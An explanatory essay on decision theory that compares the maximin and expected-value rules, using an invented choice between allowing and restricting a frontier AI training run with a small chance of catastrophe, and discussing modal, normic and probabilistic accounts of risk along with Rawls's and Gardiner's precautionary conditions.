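# Maximin versus expected value when catastrophe is improbable

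## What are the two rules, and what does each need to know?

Maximin and expected value are two of the best-known rules in decision theory for choosing between options whose results are uncertain. Maximin picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Expected value multiplies the goodness or badness of each possible result by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. The rules differ most sharply when a disaster is possible but improbable, because only expected value depends on how probable the disaster is. Training the most capable AI models is a choice of this kind if it is likely to bring large benefits but carries a small chance of catastrophe.

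In a deliberately crude version of the problem, a government can either allow a training run or restrict it. Allowing the run makes the world 1 unit better off if it goes well and 999 units worse off if it ends in catastrophe. Restricting it leaves things where they are, at 0. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| | The model would turn out well | The model would cause a catastrophe | Worst outcome |
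|---|---|---|---|
| **Train** | +1 | −999 | −999 |
| **Restrict** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows are the options. The columns are states, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes as things outside the decision-maker's control that influence the result. Each cell is an outcome, and its number is a utility, a measure of how good that outcome is. Exactly one state holds, and no state may make an option impossible. The headings say "would" because a column headed "A catastrophe happens" would rule out restricting, which prevents the catastrophe in this example.

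Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, reports a consensus among decision theorists against choosing an option that some alternative matches in every state and beats in at least one. That consensus doesn't settle this choice, because training is better by 1 in the first column and worse by 999 in the second. The government therefore needs a rule for weighing the gain against the loss.

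### Applying the rules

Write u(a, s) for the utility of option a in state s. Maximin then gives the instruction:

choose the option a that maximises minₛ u(a, s)

The inner part, minₛ u(a, s), is the lowest number in option a's row. Decision theorists call it the option's security level. The security level is −999 for training and 0 for restricting, so restricting is the maximin choice.

Expected value also needs p(s), the probability of each state, a number between 0 and 1. The probabilities of all the states add up to 1. The instruction becomes:

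choose the option a that maximises Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

If p is the probability that the model would cause a catastrophe, training has an expected value of (1 − p) · 1 + p · (−999) = 1 − 1000p. Restricting has an expected value of 0 whatever p is. The expected value rule therefore favours training when p is below the break-even probability of 0.001, and restricting when p is above it. For example, training has an expected value of +0.9 when p is one in ten thousand and −9 when p is one in a hundred. Maximin favours restricting at both of these probabilities, and also at one in a trillion.

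With only two states, it is hard to see how much of the table maximin ignores. *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, a tutorial by the mathematician Sniedovich, gives a larger table with three options, five states and payoffs in dollars. The last column, added here, gives the expected payoff if all five states are equally probable.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | Worst | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
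| **Option 1** | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 5.6 |
| **Option 2** | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5.4 |
| **Option 3** | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6.2 |

Maximin selects option 1 because none of its values is below 4, while option 3 includes a 3. Option 3 has higher values in three of the five states and the higher average, but maximin compares only the lowest value in each row. If the 3 were a 5, maximin would select option 3. Values above the lowest in their row don't affect the choice, however high they are.

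### A ranking or a measurement

Maximin requires two things, the first of which is a list of the states that could obtain. Manski describes such a list as one of "known unknowns" and points out that decision theory does not address possibilities nobody has thought of. The list matters more under maximin than under expected value, because maximin counts an outlandish state with a terrible outcome in full once it is listed, while expected value can give it a tiny weight.

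Second, maximin needs a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. The ranking must cover all the options, so that the worst result of training can be compared with the worst result of restricting, but it need not show how far apart the outcomes are. The only value judgment the rule requires here is that catastrophe is worse than forgoing the new model.

Expected value also requires the distances between utilities, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A walker decides whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Suppose getting wet has utility 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker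 should leave it. Both scales put the outcomes in the same order, so maximin favors the umbrella on both. The expected-value choice changes because the umbrella's utility is halfway between the worst and best outcomes on the first scale but only a third of the way up on the second.

The same thing happens in the training decision if the payoff for catastrophe is −9 instead of −999. The outcomes keep the same order, so maximin still favors restricting. But at a one-in-a-hundred probability of catastrophe, the expected value of training rises from −9 to +0.9, so the expected value rule switches from restricting to training.

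Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what expected value recommends. The good outcome can therefore score 1 or 50, as long as the other utilities are rescaled to match. The ratio of loss to gain does matter. In the table, catastrophe loses 999 times as much as success gains, measured from the position under restriction. Anyone who relies on the expected-value verdict has to defend that ratio, or something near it, as well as a probability.

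### Expected value and expected utility

The older form of the expected value rule maximised expected money. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, translated 1954), the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli described the calculation he believed was generally accepted, in which each possible gain is multiplied by the number of equally probable cases in which it occurs, and the sum is divided by the total number of cases. He thought this was the wrong thing to maximise. *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, by Schmeidler and Wakker, recounts how his alternative came out of the St Petersburg paradox. Somebody flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays the gambler 2 dollars if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The chance of stopping at flip k is 1/2ᵏ and the prize is 2ᵏ dollars, so each possible stopping point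 adds one dollar to the expected payoff. There is no last stopping point, so the expected payoff is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play.

Bernoulli answered that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many, and he proposed measuring the worth of money by its logarithm. On that measure, ignoring whatever else the gambler owns, the game is worth as much as a certain 4 dollars. The idea also explains why two sensible people can treat the same gamble differently. A ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing has an expected payoff of 10,000, and Bernoulli thought it reasonable for a rich man to pay 9,000 for it, but not for a pauper. The revised rule, called expected utility, averages what the outcomes are worth to the chooser rather than the amounts of money.

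The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility its usual modern form in 1944. They proved that if a person's preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, the person's choices maximise the expectation of some utility function. On their account, utilities are derived from preferences, so the −999 in the table would only record that the government is indifferent between restricting and a training run with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The number could not then be used to justify that indifference.

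On another reading, utilities measure how good outcomes are, regardless of what anyone prefers. The philosopher John Broome has defended a version of this view. The running example uses this second reading. Its numbers represent the value of outcomes to the world, assigned before anyone considers gambles, and "expected value" means the probability-weighted sum of those numbers. The arithmetic is the same as for expected utility, but on this reading someone can accept the −999 and still ask whether averaging is the right way to treat it.

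### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

Some theorists interpret the probability p(s) in the formula as a person's degree of confidence, others as an objective chance, and others as the confidence that the evidence warrants. Anyone can assign a probability to anything on the first interpretation, but on the other two there may be no probability to assign.

The standard terms for this difference come from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he reserved "risk" for cases in which the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar instances is known, from calculation or from past statistics, as it is for an insurer. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is too unlike any other. "Knightian uncertainty" now means a situation in which people can list the outcomes but cannot justify any probabilities for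 them. Manski calls this "ambiguity", a term he takes from Daniel Ellsberg.

Knight's views support worst-case reasoning less than the use of his name suggests. He held that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to someone facing a single case, because people express their estimate as a probability and treat it like any other. But he thought intelligent people rarely regard one case as wholly isolated, and the only exception he named was a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life. A choice that might end in global catastrophe looks much like that exception. Knight drew the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty to explain how businesses and markets cope with the unknown, and he did not recommend maximin.

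Some cases fall between a known probability and none at all. In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher Stefánsson sorts catastrophes by how much people know about their likelihood. Scientists can calculate the probability of an asteroid strike with good confidence. For a climate catastrophe, they may be able to say only that it is at least as probable as some reference event, such as drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of ten. For other catastrophes, people know only that they could happen. Stefánsson puts human extinction caused by AI in this last group because he thinks experts who offer a figure would admit to guessing. He says the responses a decision-maker might consider in such cases include maximin, waiting for better information and keeping options open.

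Expected value can often be applied with partial information, though. In the running example, the government doesn't have to know p exactly, only whether it is above or below 0.001. A rough bound can show this even when an exact figure is unavailable, but not if the credible range for p includes values on both sides of 0.001.

### Where maximin came from

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, brought the rule into decision theory. He outlined it in 1939 and connected it with game theory in 1945. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald 1950) contains the full treatment. Wald counted losses where the table above counts gains, so in his version the same rule minimises the maximum loss and is called "minimax".

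One of Wald's examples is a factory inspector who can test a sample from a batch of goods and must accept or reject the batch without knowing what proportion is defective. For any given proportion, a procedure for sampling and deciding has an average loss, which Wald called its risk (a different sense from Knight's). The minimax rule is to choose the procedure whose highest risk, across all possible proportions, is lowest. Wald thought this seemed reasonable when no probability distribution over the unknown proportions exists, or when the experimenter does not know it. He compared the problem to a game against Nature. He conceded that we can hardly say Nature wants to harm us, but called it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did. According to the history-of-mathematics archive MacTutor, there is some disagreement about how much of this he owed to von Neumann's 1928 paper on games.

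Wald's rule is less strict than the one in the table. It calculates an option's expected value under each probability distribution the experimenter can't rule out, and judges the option by the lowest. If the government knew that the chance of catastrophe was one in ten thousand, only one distribution would remain, so Wald's rule would reduce to expected value and allow the training. A maximin rule that restricts training even when the odds are known goes further than Wald's, and his reason for considering the worst case, that the probabilities are unknown, does not justify it.

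He also proved that, under general conditions, a minimax choice is the best choice for someone who follows expected value using a particularly unfavourable set of probabilities. In the running example, any probability of catastrophe of 0.001 or more gives this result. A government that follows maximin therefore makes the same choice as one that follows expected value and believes catastrophe is at least that likely, but the maximin government never has to state or defend that belief.

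### What a restriction restricts

"Restrict" can mean several policies. Training a model means passing huge quantities of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its performance. A frontier training run aims to match or surpass the most capable existing models, and developers measure its size in compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. A temporary pause forbids frontier runs until a set date or until developers meet some condition, such as a safety standard. A slower pace bans no run outright but spaces runs out or limits how much bigger each can be than the last. A compute cap bans only runs above a fixed number of operations, so models can still improve as developers learn to get more out of the same compute. A prohibition bans frontier runs with no end date.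 The 0s in the table fit a prohibition that everybody obeys, which gives up the +1 and removes the −999. A pause followed by the same training run only postpones the possible gain and the possible catastrophe, unless people use the time to make catastrophe less likely. A cap or a slower pace may leave part of the gain and part of the danger in place.

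## Which possible outcomes should a worst-case rule count?

Suppose the government learns that training cannot end in catastrophe. It crosses out the second column of its table, the worst result of training rises from −999 to +1, and maximin switches from restricting to training. A mere fall in the probability of catastrophe, even from 0.9 to 0.000001, changes nothing. Maximin is therefore a modal criterion, meaning a rule that depends on which outcomes are possible, or close to actuality, and not on how probable they are. ("Modal" is the philosophers' adjective for anything to do with possibility and necessity.)

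The running example has two invented states, and we can add a third in which a plague is coming that only the new model could stop.

| | The model would turn out well | The model would cause a catastrophe | Only the model could stop a coming plague |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Train** | +1 | −999 | +1 |
| **Restrict** | 0 | 0 | −999 |

With the first column alone, maximin selects training. Adding the catastrophe switches the choice to restricting, and replacing the catastrophe with the plague switches it back to training. With all three columns, both options have a worst outcome of −999, so maximin ranks them equally. They would still tie if the plague were a thousand times less likely than the catastrophe.

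### Logical and physical possibility

The most inclusive policy is to count every outcome that can be described without contradiction. Almost any option could then end in disaster. For example, restricting AI could start a war, and so could allowing it. If the same worst outcome is possible under every option, all the options have the same security level and maximin cannot rank them. Comparing the second-worst outcomes doesn't break the tie, because those are also the same for every option. There may not even be a worst outcome, since for any disaster one can usually describe a slightly larger one, and then the minimum in the formula does not exist.

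Limiting the list to physically possible outcomes removes very little. The laws of physics allow wars, plagues and asteroid strikes, as well as extremely improbable events. Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, give the example of a single uranium-238 atom, which can decay spontaneously but has only a one in several billion chance of doing so within the next year. If someone wired a bomb to explode when that atom decayed, a rule that counted every physically possible outcome would count the explosion in full.

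### What the evidence leaves open

Decision-makers usually rule out outcomes because of what they know about their circumstances, rather than because of the laws of nature. The American philosopher Isaac Levi built a theory around this practice in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). At any time, a person takes some things as settled and uses them as premises without further checking. A hypothesis is a "serious possibility" for that person if it is consistent with everything they take as settled. Serious possibility has no degrees, but the person can then use probabilities to weigh the serious possibilities against one another. Even a hypothesis with zero probability can remain a serious possibility, just as a dart that hits a board lands on an exact point that it had zero probability of hitting.

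Levi's notion suits maximin because it sorts outcomes into those that count and those that don't, and fewer count as people learn more. A government that takes it as settled that a small weather-forecasting model can't cause a global catastrophe may leave catastrophe out of its table and allow the training. Few people could take it as settled that a frontier model can't cause one, or that no plague is coming that only a frontier model could stop. Both possibilities therefore stay in the table, and the options tie again. The less a government regards as settled, the more disasters it has to list for every option. Maximin therefore can't guide an extremely open-minded government, and it lets a dogmatic one do whatever it has already decided is safe.

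The difficulty is now deciding when to regard something as settled. Doing so whenever the alternative is improbable enough leads to a contradiction in a fair lottery with a million tickets and one certain winner. The holder of each ticket may regard it as settled that the ticket will lose, but anyone who combines these conclusions must deny that any ticket will win. Other writers on worst-case reasoning use a looser filter, such as Stephen Gardiner's requirement that the outcomes be "realistic", but they also need a test for which outcomes pass.

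### Closeness to the actual world

Another approach is to judge outcomes by how easily they could come about. Philosophers call a complete way things might have been a possible world, and many follow David Lewis in ordering these worlds by their similarity to the actual one. An event is modally close if little would have to change for it to occur. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine contrasts the breakdown of a worn-out car, which would take only one more failed part, with the writer winning the Olympic 100 metres, which would take an incredible run of events.

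The modal account of risk came from the theory of knowledge, through an example about lotteries. Someone holds a ticket with odds of fourteen million to one against it. The draw has taken place, but the holder hasn't heard the result and believes, purely because of the odds, that the ticket has lost. The belief is true, but most philosophers deny that the holder knows it. They accept that someone who reads the losing result in a reliable newspaper does know. Yet newspapers misprint numbers more often than once in fourteen million times, so ranking the two beliefs by probability seems to put them in the wrong order. Yang (2021), in *What's Wrong with Modal Conceptions of Luck and Risk*, describes both cases before criticising how Duncan Pritchard, the main defender of the modal account, uses them.

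A common explanation is that knowledge requires safety from error, and that a belief is safe only if it is true in all the close worlds where the person forms it in the same way. A few balls falling differently would have made the ticket a winner, so the first belief is false in a very close world. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, argues that safety has a modal structure, not a probabilistic one. If no close world contains a fire and no close world contains a flood, then no close world contains either, whereas many small probabilities of danger can add up to a large one.

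Pritchard turned this idea into a general theory of risk in *Risk* (2015). On his modal account, the risk of an unwanted event depends on how close the nearest possible world containing it is to the actual world, not on the event's probability. His main argument compares two bombs hidden in populated areas, neither of which anyone can find in time. The first explodes if six particular numbers come up in a national lottery. The second explodes only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates odds of fourteen million to one against each explosion. He judges the lottery bomb far riskier because it could so easily go off.

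Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, put the two cases to 105 people. Their results support Pritchard's claim that people tend to prefer facing the far-fetched bomb, but most respondents judged the two risks equal, and only about a third judged the far-fetched bomb less risky. The preference may also have a simpler explanation. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 on a football upset like the one in the story. If the three triggers are independent and each has roughly those odds, the chance of the explosion is about one in 125 billion, so people who reject the stipulated figure without saying so are right to fear the far-fetched bomb less. The cases therefore give only modest support to the view that people measure risk by closeness.

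The account is meant to guide conduct as well as to describe intuitions. *Against the Odds*, by Helmreich and Pritchard, turns it into a legal test for negligence. The familiar test, the Hand formula, compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss, which is close to an expected value calculation. Helmreich and Pritchard want courts to judge due care modally instead, by how easily the harm could have occurred.

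### Maximin over close worlds

Closeness gives maximin a way to choose its columns. Write d(s) for the distance from the actual world to the nearest world in which state s holds, and choose a cutoff k. The states that count are those with d(s) ≤ k, and the instruction becomes:

choose the option a that maximises min u(a, s), taken over the states s with d(s) ≤ k

"Modal maximin" is a convenient label for maximin applied to any stated set of possibilities, whether Levi's serious possibilities, the physically possible states or, as here, the close ones. If k is large enough to include every state, the close-world version is the same as unrestricted maximin. If k is 0, only the actual state counts, and the rule is to choose whatever is in fact best, which helps only someone who already knows everything relevant.

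Between those extremes, the rule can break ties. Modal maximin selects restricting if only the catastrophe lies within the cutoff, and training if only the plague does. Raising k can never improve an option's security level, because it only adds states, but it can change the verdict several times. The ordering of worlds does not determine where to set k.

The modal account's definition of risk does not use probability. Ebert and colleagues illustrate this with a third bomb, which explodes if six particular numbers come up in a lottery that draws from 99 balls instead of 49. The odds are about a billion to one, but the explosion still requires only that six balls fall in a certain way. On the modal account, this bomb is therefore as risky as the ordinary lottery bomb and riskier than the far-fetched one. Under modal maximin, a cutoff that includes the 49-ball bomb also includes the 99-ball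 bomb, and would do so even if the organisers added a million more balls. A defender of maximin may accept this as a feature of the rule, but it is harder to accept as an account of how worried people should be.

### Asbestos in the wall

Ebert and colleagues' main objection is that the modal account implies that anything true is at maximum risk of being true, because no world resembles the actual world more than the actual world itself. Suppose someone is about to drill into the wall of a house built in Western Australia in the 1970s. If the wall contains asbestos, the risk that it does is as high as a risk can be, so the risk can be low only if there is no asbestos. Nobody can then judge the risk low without believing that the wall is free of asbestos, which is what the driller is unsure about.

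The problem does not arise when someone judges a risk to be high. Ebert and colleagues grant that people can judge a lottery result to be at high modal risk without any view on whether it will come up. Modal maximin therefore makes it easier to list a catastrophe than to exclude one. The government can list the catastrophe without knowing whether the model would cause one, provided it can see that little would have to change for that to happen. To exclude it, the government must judge that no close world contains it. The actual world is one of the close worlds, so the government must already judge that this model would not cause a catastrophe, and a government that can judge that has little need for a worst-case rule. Given the table's assumptions, "The model would cause a catastrophe" is also already true or false when the government chooses, which makes it more like the asbestos than a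 future lottery draw.

According to O'Sullivan and Mace's *Reverse-Engineering Risk* (2024), Pritchard has replied that the objection confuses the actual risk with a reasonable assessment of it. Risk is an objective feature of the world, and people with incomplete evidence can reasonably misjudge it, as they can misjudge anything else. The driller may reasonably think the risk is low and be wrong.

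Martin Smith, one of the three who raised the objection, replies with an analogy in *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023). Suppose a friend advises the driller to go ahead as long as no wall in the neighbourhood contains asbestos. The advice is sound but useless, because following it requires judging the wall to be drilled, and once the driller can do that, the other walls don't matter. "Drill if the modal risk is low" has the same defect, because following it requires checking the actual world as well as all its neighbours. Smith argues that people should be able to judge a risk low, and act on that, without being in a position to judge that the feared thing is absent. Pritchard's distinction doesn't make this possible, so Smith's position is the stronger one for making decisions.

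The modal account still has some merit as a description of danger. Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, accepts that all truths are maximally risky and argues that this follows from treating risk as the opposite of safety. Anyone who gets shot, for example, was not safe from being shot. Similarly, if there is enough nuclear waste under John's garden to kill residents within a month, and John has lived there for longer than that, he is at high risk of dying from radiation whatever evidence he has. Grossi says it would be strange to add that the risk of there being any waste was low. This seems right about the danger John is in, but it would not have helped him decide whether to buy the house. Grossi also keeps a probabilistic notion of risk alongside the modal one.

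The close-world rule could be revised to rank only the worlds that the evidence leaves open, which would combine Levi's list with a measure of distance. In *Knowledge, justification, and (a sort of) safe belief*, Whiting (2018) similarly defines a kind of safety for beliefs over epistemically possible worlds, roughly those that might be actual for all a person knows. O'Sullivan and Mace think an evidence-based theory of risk could handle the asbestos case, but they point out that it would no longer measure distance from the actual world, giving up the objectivity Pritchard wants. It would still treat lottery bombs with different odds as equally risky.

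### Normality in place of closeness

Ebert and colleagues instead order events by how abnormal they are. An event is abnormal in their sense if it would need some special explanation, given the evidence. A car's failure to start needs one, such as a dead battery. Six particular numbers coming up in a lottery doesn't, although that result is very improbable, because some six had to come up. On this "normic" account, the risk of an event depends on how normal the most normal world containing it is. The lottery bomb is riskier than the far-fetched one, as on Pritchard's account, because the horse, the football score and the Polish sentence would all need explaining.

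The account also explains how the driller can correctly judge a risk low even if the wall later turns out to contain asbestos. Abnormal things happen all the time, so the actual world need not be among the most normal ones. A normic version of modal maximin replaces the distance d(s) with a degree of abnormality and counts every state up to some chosen degree. The government could then leave catastrophe off its list without first knowing that the model is safe.

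The normic rule can assign a low risk to an outcome that someone knows will happen, though. Hirvelä and Paterson imagine someone who has snapped pens and other thin rods, always into two pieces, and is about to bend a stick of dry spaghetti for the first time. Three pieces would be abnormal on this evidence, so the normic risk of that outcome is low. But dry spaghetti bent from both ends breaks into three or more pieces, as physics predicts. A defender can reply that the low rating was correct given what the person knew. Hirvelä and Paterson answer by having the person keep breaking spaghetti until they know that the next stick will break into three as well. That result would still call for an explanation the person doesn't have, so the normic account still rates it as low-risk.

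The spaghetti case matters for any worst-case rule applied to new technology. The first event of a new kind is nearly always abnormal relative to the evidence of people who have not seen one. A normic cutoff would therefore tend to exclude such events, even where a better understanding of the mechanism would show them to be likely. Ebert and colleagues concede that normality can't supply everything people need from a notion of risk, and they treat it as one legitimate notion alongside probability. A decision-maker still has to choose which notion applies to a given decision.

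### Letting the share of worlds count

Under both closeness and normality, risks also never add up. In *Metaphysics of risk and luck*, Hirvelä describes two people who bet on one roll of a 20-sided die. One loses 5 euros if it lands on 2, and the other loses the same amount if it lands on anything above 1. The nearest world in which the first person loses is as close as the nearest world in which the second does, so the modal account gives them equal risks, although the first has a 1-in-20 chance of losing and the second a 19-in-20 chance.

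Ebert and colleagues see some merit in not adding up small risks, because established practices seem to rely on it. A court convicts a defendant of theft if the prosecution proves each element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, without adding up the remaining doubts. Regulators do much the same when they ignore each of several tiny risks. Hirvelä and Paterson think such shortcuts are sometimes practical but that small risks plainly accumulate. A catastrophe with ten thousand separate remote causes should worry a government more than one with a single remote cause, but modal maximin ignores both.

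Their alternative, the unified theory of risk, uses both the closeness of worlds and the share of them in which an event occurs. Each possible world w gets a similarity score sim(w), which is 1 for the actual world and lower, but always above 0, for the others. The risk of an event E is:

R(E) = (sum of sim(w) over the worlds where E occurs) ÷ (sum of sim(w) over all worlds)

Hirvelä and Paterson illustrate the calculation with five worlds whose scores are 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 3. If a catastrophe occurs only in the most distant world, its risk is 0.1 ÷ 3, or about 0.033. If it also occurs in the world with a score of 0.5, its risk rises to 0.6 ÷ 3, or 0.2. An event that occurs only in the actual world has a risk of one third, so an event that actually occurs no longer automatically has the maximum risk. The theory also correctly ranks the billion-to-one lottery bomb as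 less risky than the fourteen-million-to-one bomb.

These risk scores obey the axioms of probability. Hirvelä and Paterson acknowledge this but deny that their theory just repeats the probabilistic one, because it also requires closer worlds to weigh more than distant ones. They suggest that it can be thought of as advice on how to set prior probabilities, the ones people hold before taking in new evidence. They also count it as an advantage that the scores can replace probabilities in decision theory. In the running example, applying the expected value rule with the risk score of 0.033 in place of an ordinary probability gives training a value of 1 − 1000 × 0.033, or about −32.

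The unified theory may well be the best account of risk in this group, but it doesn't help maximin. No world has a similarity of zero, so every possible outcome has a positive risk score, and if a worst-case rule counts all outcomes with positive scores, the options tie again. The rule could discard outcomes with very low scores, but since the scores behave like probabilities, this amounts to ignoring improbable outcomes. The verdict would then depend on how probable the catastrophe is, which a modal criterion was supposed to avoid.

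### Events without precedent

The closeness of a lottery win is easy to judge because everybody understands how the balls fall, but the closeness of a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened is much harder to judge. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* criticizes the modal and normic accounts partly because they demand more knowledge than probability does. To estimate an outcome's probability, or a range for it, a person needs some idea of how likely the outcome is, but judging its closeness also requires knowing what the actual world is like in the relevant respects and how the outcome ranks against other possibilities.

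The same paper's second objection is that the modal account makes the risk of radical change low by definition, because a world transformed by a new technology is very unlike the present one. The paper gives existential risk from AI as an example and observes that people who worry about AI safety would hardly accept this as a reason to stop worrying. Radical changes do happen, as they did with telephones, cars and electricity.

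This second complaint depends on how one measures distance. The lottery bomb would also change a city beyond recognition, yet Pritchard calls its explosion close because only a few balls have to fall differently. He needs to measure distance by the change required to set off the event, not the size of its result, and by that measure a vast catastrophe can be very close.

The complaint about knowledge still applies, and even more strongly. To place an AI catastrophe on the scale, the government would have to know what would set it off. The catastrophe is distant if it would take the failure of many separate, robust safeguards, but no distance away if ordinary training already produces a model that would cause one. People who disagree about which of these is true disagree about how the models work, and ordering possible worlds by similarity doesn't resolve that disagreement.

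### Whether probability comes back in

A person who can't trace the mechanism may judge an outcome's closeness by its likelihood. This often gives the right answer, because closeness and likelihood mostly go together, according to the article in The Philosophers' Magazine. But a government that did this would be using probabilities without stating them, so nobody could check them.

Yang makes a similar objection to Pritchard's theory of luck, which says a lucky event is one that doesn't happen in a wide class of nearby worlds. Winning a lottery that draws six numbers from 49 is luckier than winning one that draws a single number from 49. Yang argues that to say so, people must judge what share of nearby worlds contains a loss, and that they can do that only by relying on the odds. The modal account of risk and modal maximin avoid this objection because they depend only on the nearest world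 in which the event occurs. Hirvelä notes that Williamson also mentioned a version of risk based on the proportion of worlds, without committing himself to either version. Yang's objection would apply to the proportional version.

Yang asks why anyone should act on the version based on closeness alone. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.7 and there are two ways to reduce the danger. One puts up a series of barriers that would all have to fail, which makes the disaster modally distant, but the barriers are so poor that its probability rises to 0.9. The other ties the disaster to a lottery-style draw, which keeps it modally close but cuts its probability to 0.0001. Yang would choose the draw, as would almost anyone. If the cutoff falls between the two distances, modal maximin chooses the barriers. This is a strong objection wherever people know the odds. Where they don't, they can't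 make the comparison, and a defender of worst-case reasoning can fairly say that the rule is meant for such cases. But not knowing the odds also makes it hard to tell which disaster is distant.

Probability is most likely to re-enter the rule through the choice of cutoff. Lottery wins have to count as close, or the account no longer covers the cases that motivated it. Zhao and Baumann (2020), in *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries*, doubt that existing accounts of safety, whether based on closeness or normality, can explain both why people don't know that a ticket will lose and how they know ordinary things by induction. A cutoff wide enough to include lottery wins may also include many other freak events, some of which would make restricting end as badly as training. If the government counts the AI catastrophe but not the plague, it needs a reason based on how each could come about. If its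 only reason is that the plague is less likely, it is applying a probability threshold and has to defend both the threshold and the estimate behind it.

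## When is it rational to choose by the worst case?

Hardly anyone defends maximin as a rule for every decision. The American philosopher John Rawls, who made it famous outside statistics, called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. The best argument for maximin is that the safe option seems sensible when people have no idea how likely a disaster is, would gain little by risking it and could not accept the result.

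### Rawls's conditions

Rawls needed the rule for an imaginary choice. He asked which principles of justice people would agree on if they had to choose without knowing their own place in society, including their wealth, talents and religion. In 1971 he argued that people in this "original position" should look hardest at the worst place they might end up in. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the features of a situation that, in Rawls's view, make maximin plausible:

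- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, or any estimate would be extremely insecure.
- The chooser cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could lead to outcomes the chooser could hardly accept.

The lack of reliable probabilities is why a sensible person would use maximin, which ignores them. Someone who knew the odds would be throwing away useful information by using it.

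Playing safe sacrifices little when the riskier option offers only a small additional gain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example where this condition fails. One option yields 7 or 6, depending on the state, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Rawls described a series of such cases. For any positive whole number n, one option yields 0 or n and the other yields 1/n or 1. Maximin always selects the second because 1/n is more than 0. When n is 1,000, that means preferring a payoff of 0.001 or 1 to a payoff of 0 or 1,000. Rawls agreed that following the rule becomes irrational somewhere along this series, but he denied that such payoffs could arise in the choice he was discussing.

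The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable. In the version of the training decision where a plague is coming, restricting could also end at −999, so the government has no safe option.

Choosing by the worst case is rational only if the worst case would be intolerable, not merely disappointing. Sunstein imagines a new technology that would bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million at worst, when nobody can say how likely either result is. Following maximin would mean banning it. But if society can easily absorb a $10 million loss, it has no good reason to follow the rule. He also compares an option that pays 10 or −5 with one that pays 15 or −6. Maximin selects the first, which is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but much less so if it's trivial.

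These examples show that people need at least a rough idea of how far apart the outcomes are to know whether to use maximin. The rule therefore loses its apparent advantage of needing only a ranking of outcomes.

The conditions also support one another. If the gamble can gain G or lose L, measured from the safe option, the break-even probability of disaster is G ÷ (G + L). In the running example, G is 1 and L is 999, which gives 0.001. If the possible gain were only 0.1, the break-even probability would fall to about 0.0001, and if the gain were 100, it would rise to about 0.09. The less there is to gain and the more there is to lose, the surer people must be that disaster is improbable before the gamble is worth taking. This may be why Rawls later relaxed his position, saying that the lack of reliable probabilities need only be partial if the rejected options could be truly intolerable and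 the guaranteed minimum is reasonably satisfactory.

"Cares very little" can also be read more strongly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by Aldred that some outcomes are so bad that no possible gain could outweigh them. On that reading, the −999 in the table is a mistake because it gives catastrophe a finite value. This supports maximin better than a large but finite ratio of loss to gain does. It also makes the condition much harder to meet, because people who accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits evidently don't treat even death as an outcome that no gain could outweigh.

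### Gardiner's precautionary principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions to environmental policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). A precautionary principle calls for protection against serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm is likely. Many treaties include such principles, often in wording too vague to settle a particular case. Gardiner wanted a believable version that was definite enough to guide decisions, and using maximin only when Rawls's conditions hold seemed to meet both requirements.

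Sunstein begins with a choice between two options. Under option A, the chooser either receives $100 or gets shot. Under option B, the chooser either receives $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. Someone with no information about the odds seems to have good reason to take B. Sunstein points out that known odds could change this. If the chance of being shot were one in ten million and the slap were almost certain, A might be the better choice.

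Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions because the complexity of the climate system made the size and timing of the damage uncertain, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also used insurance as an everyday example and argued that people who disagree about climate precautions really disagree about whether the conditions hold.

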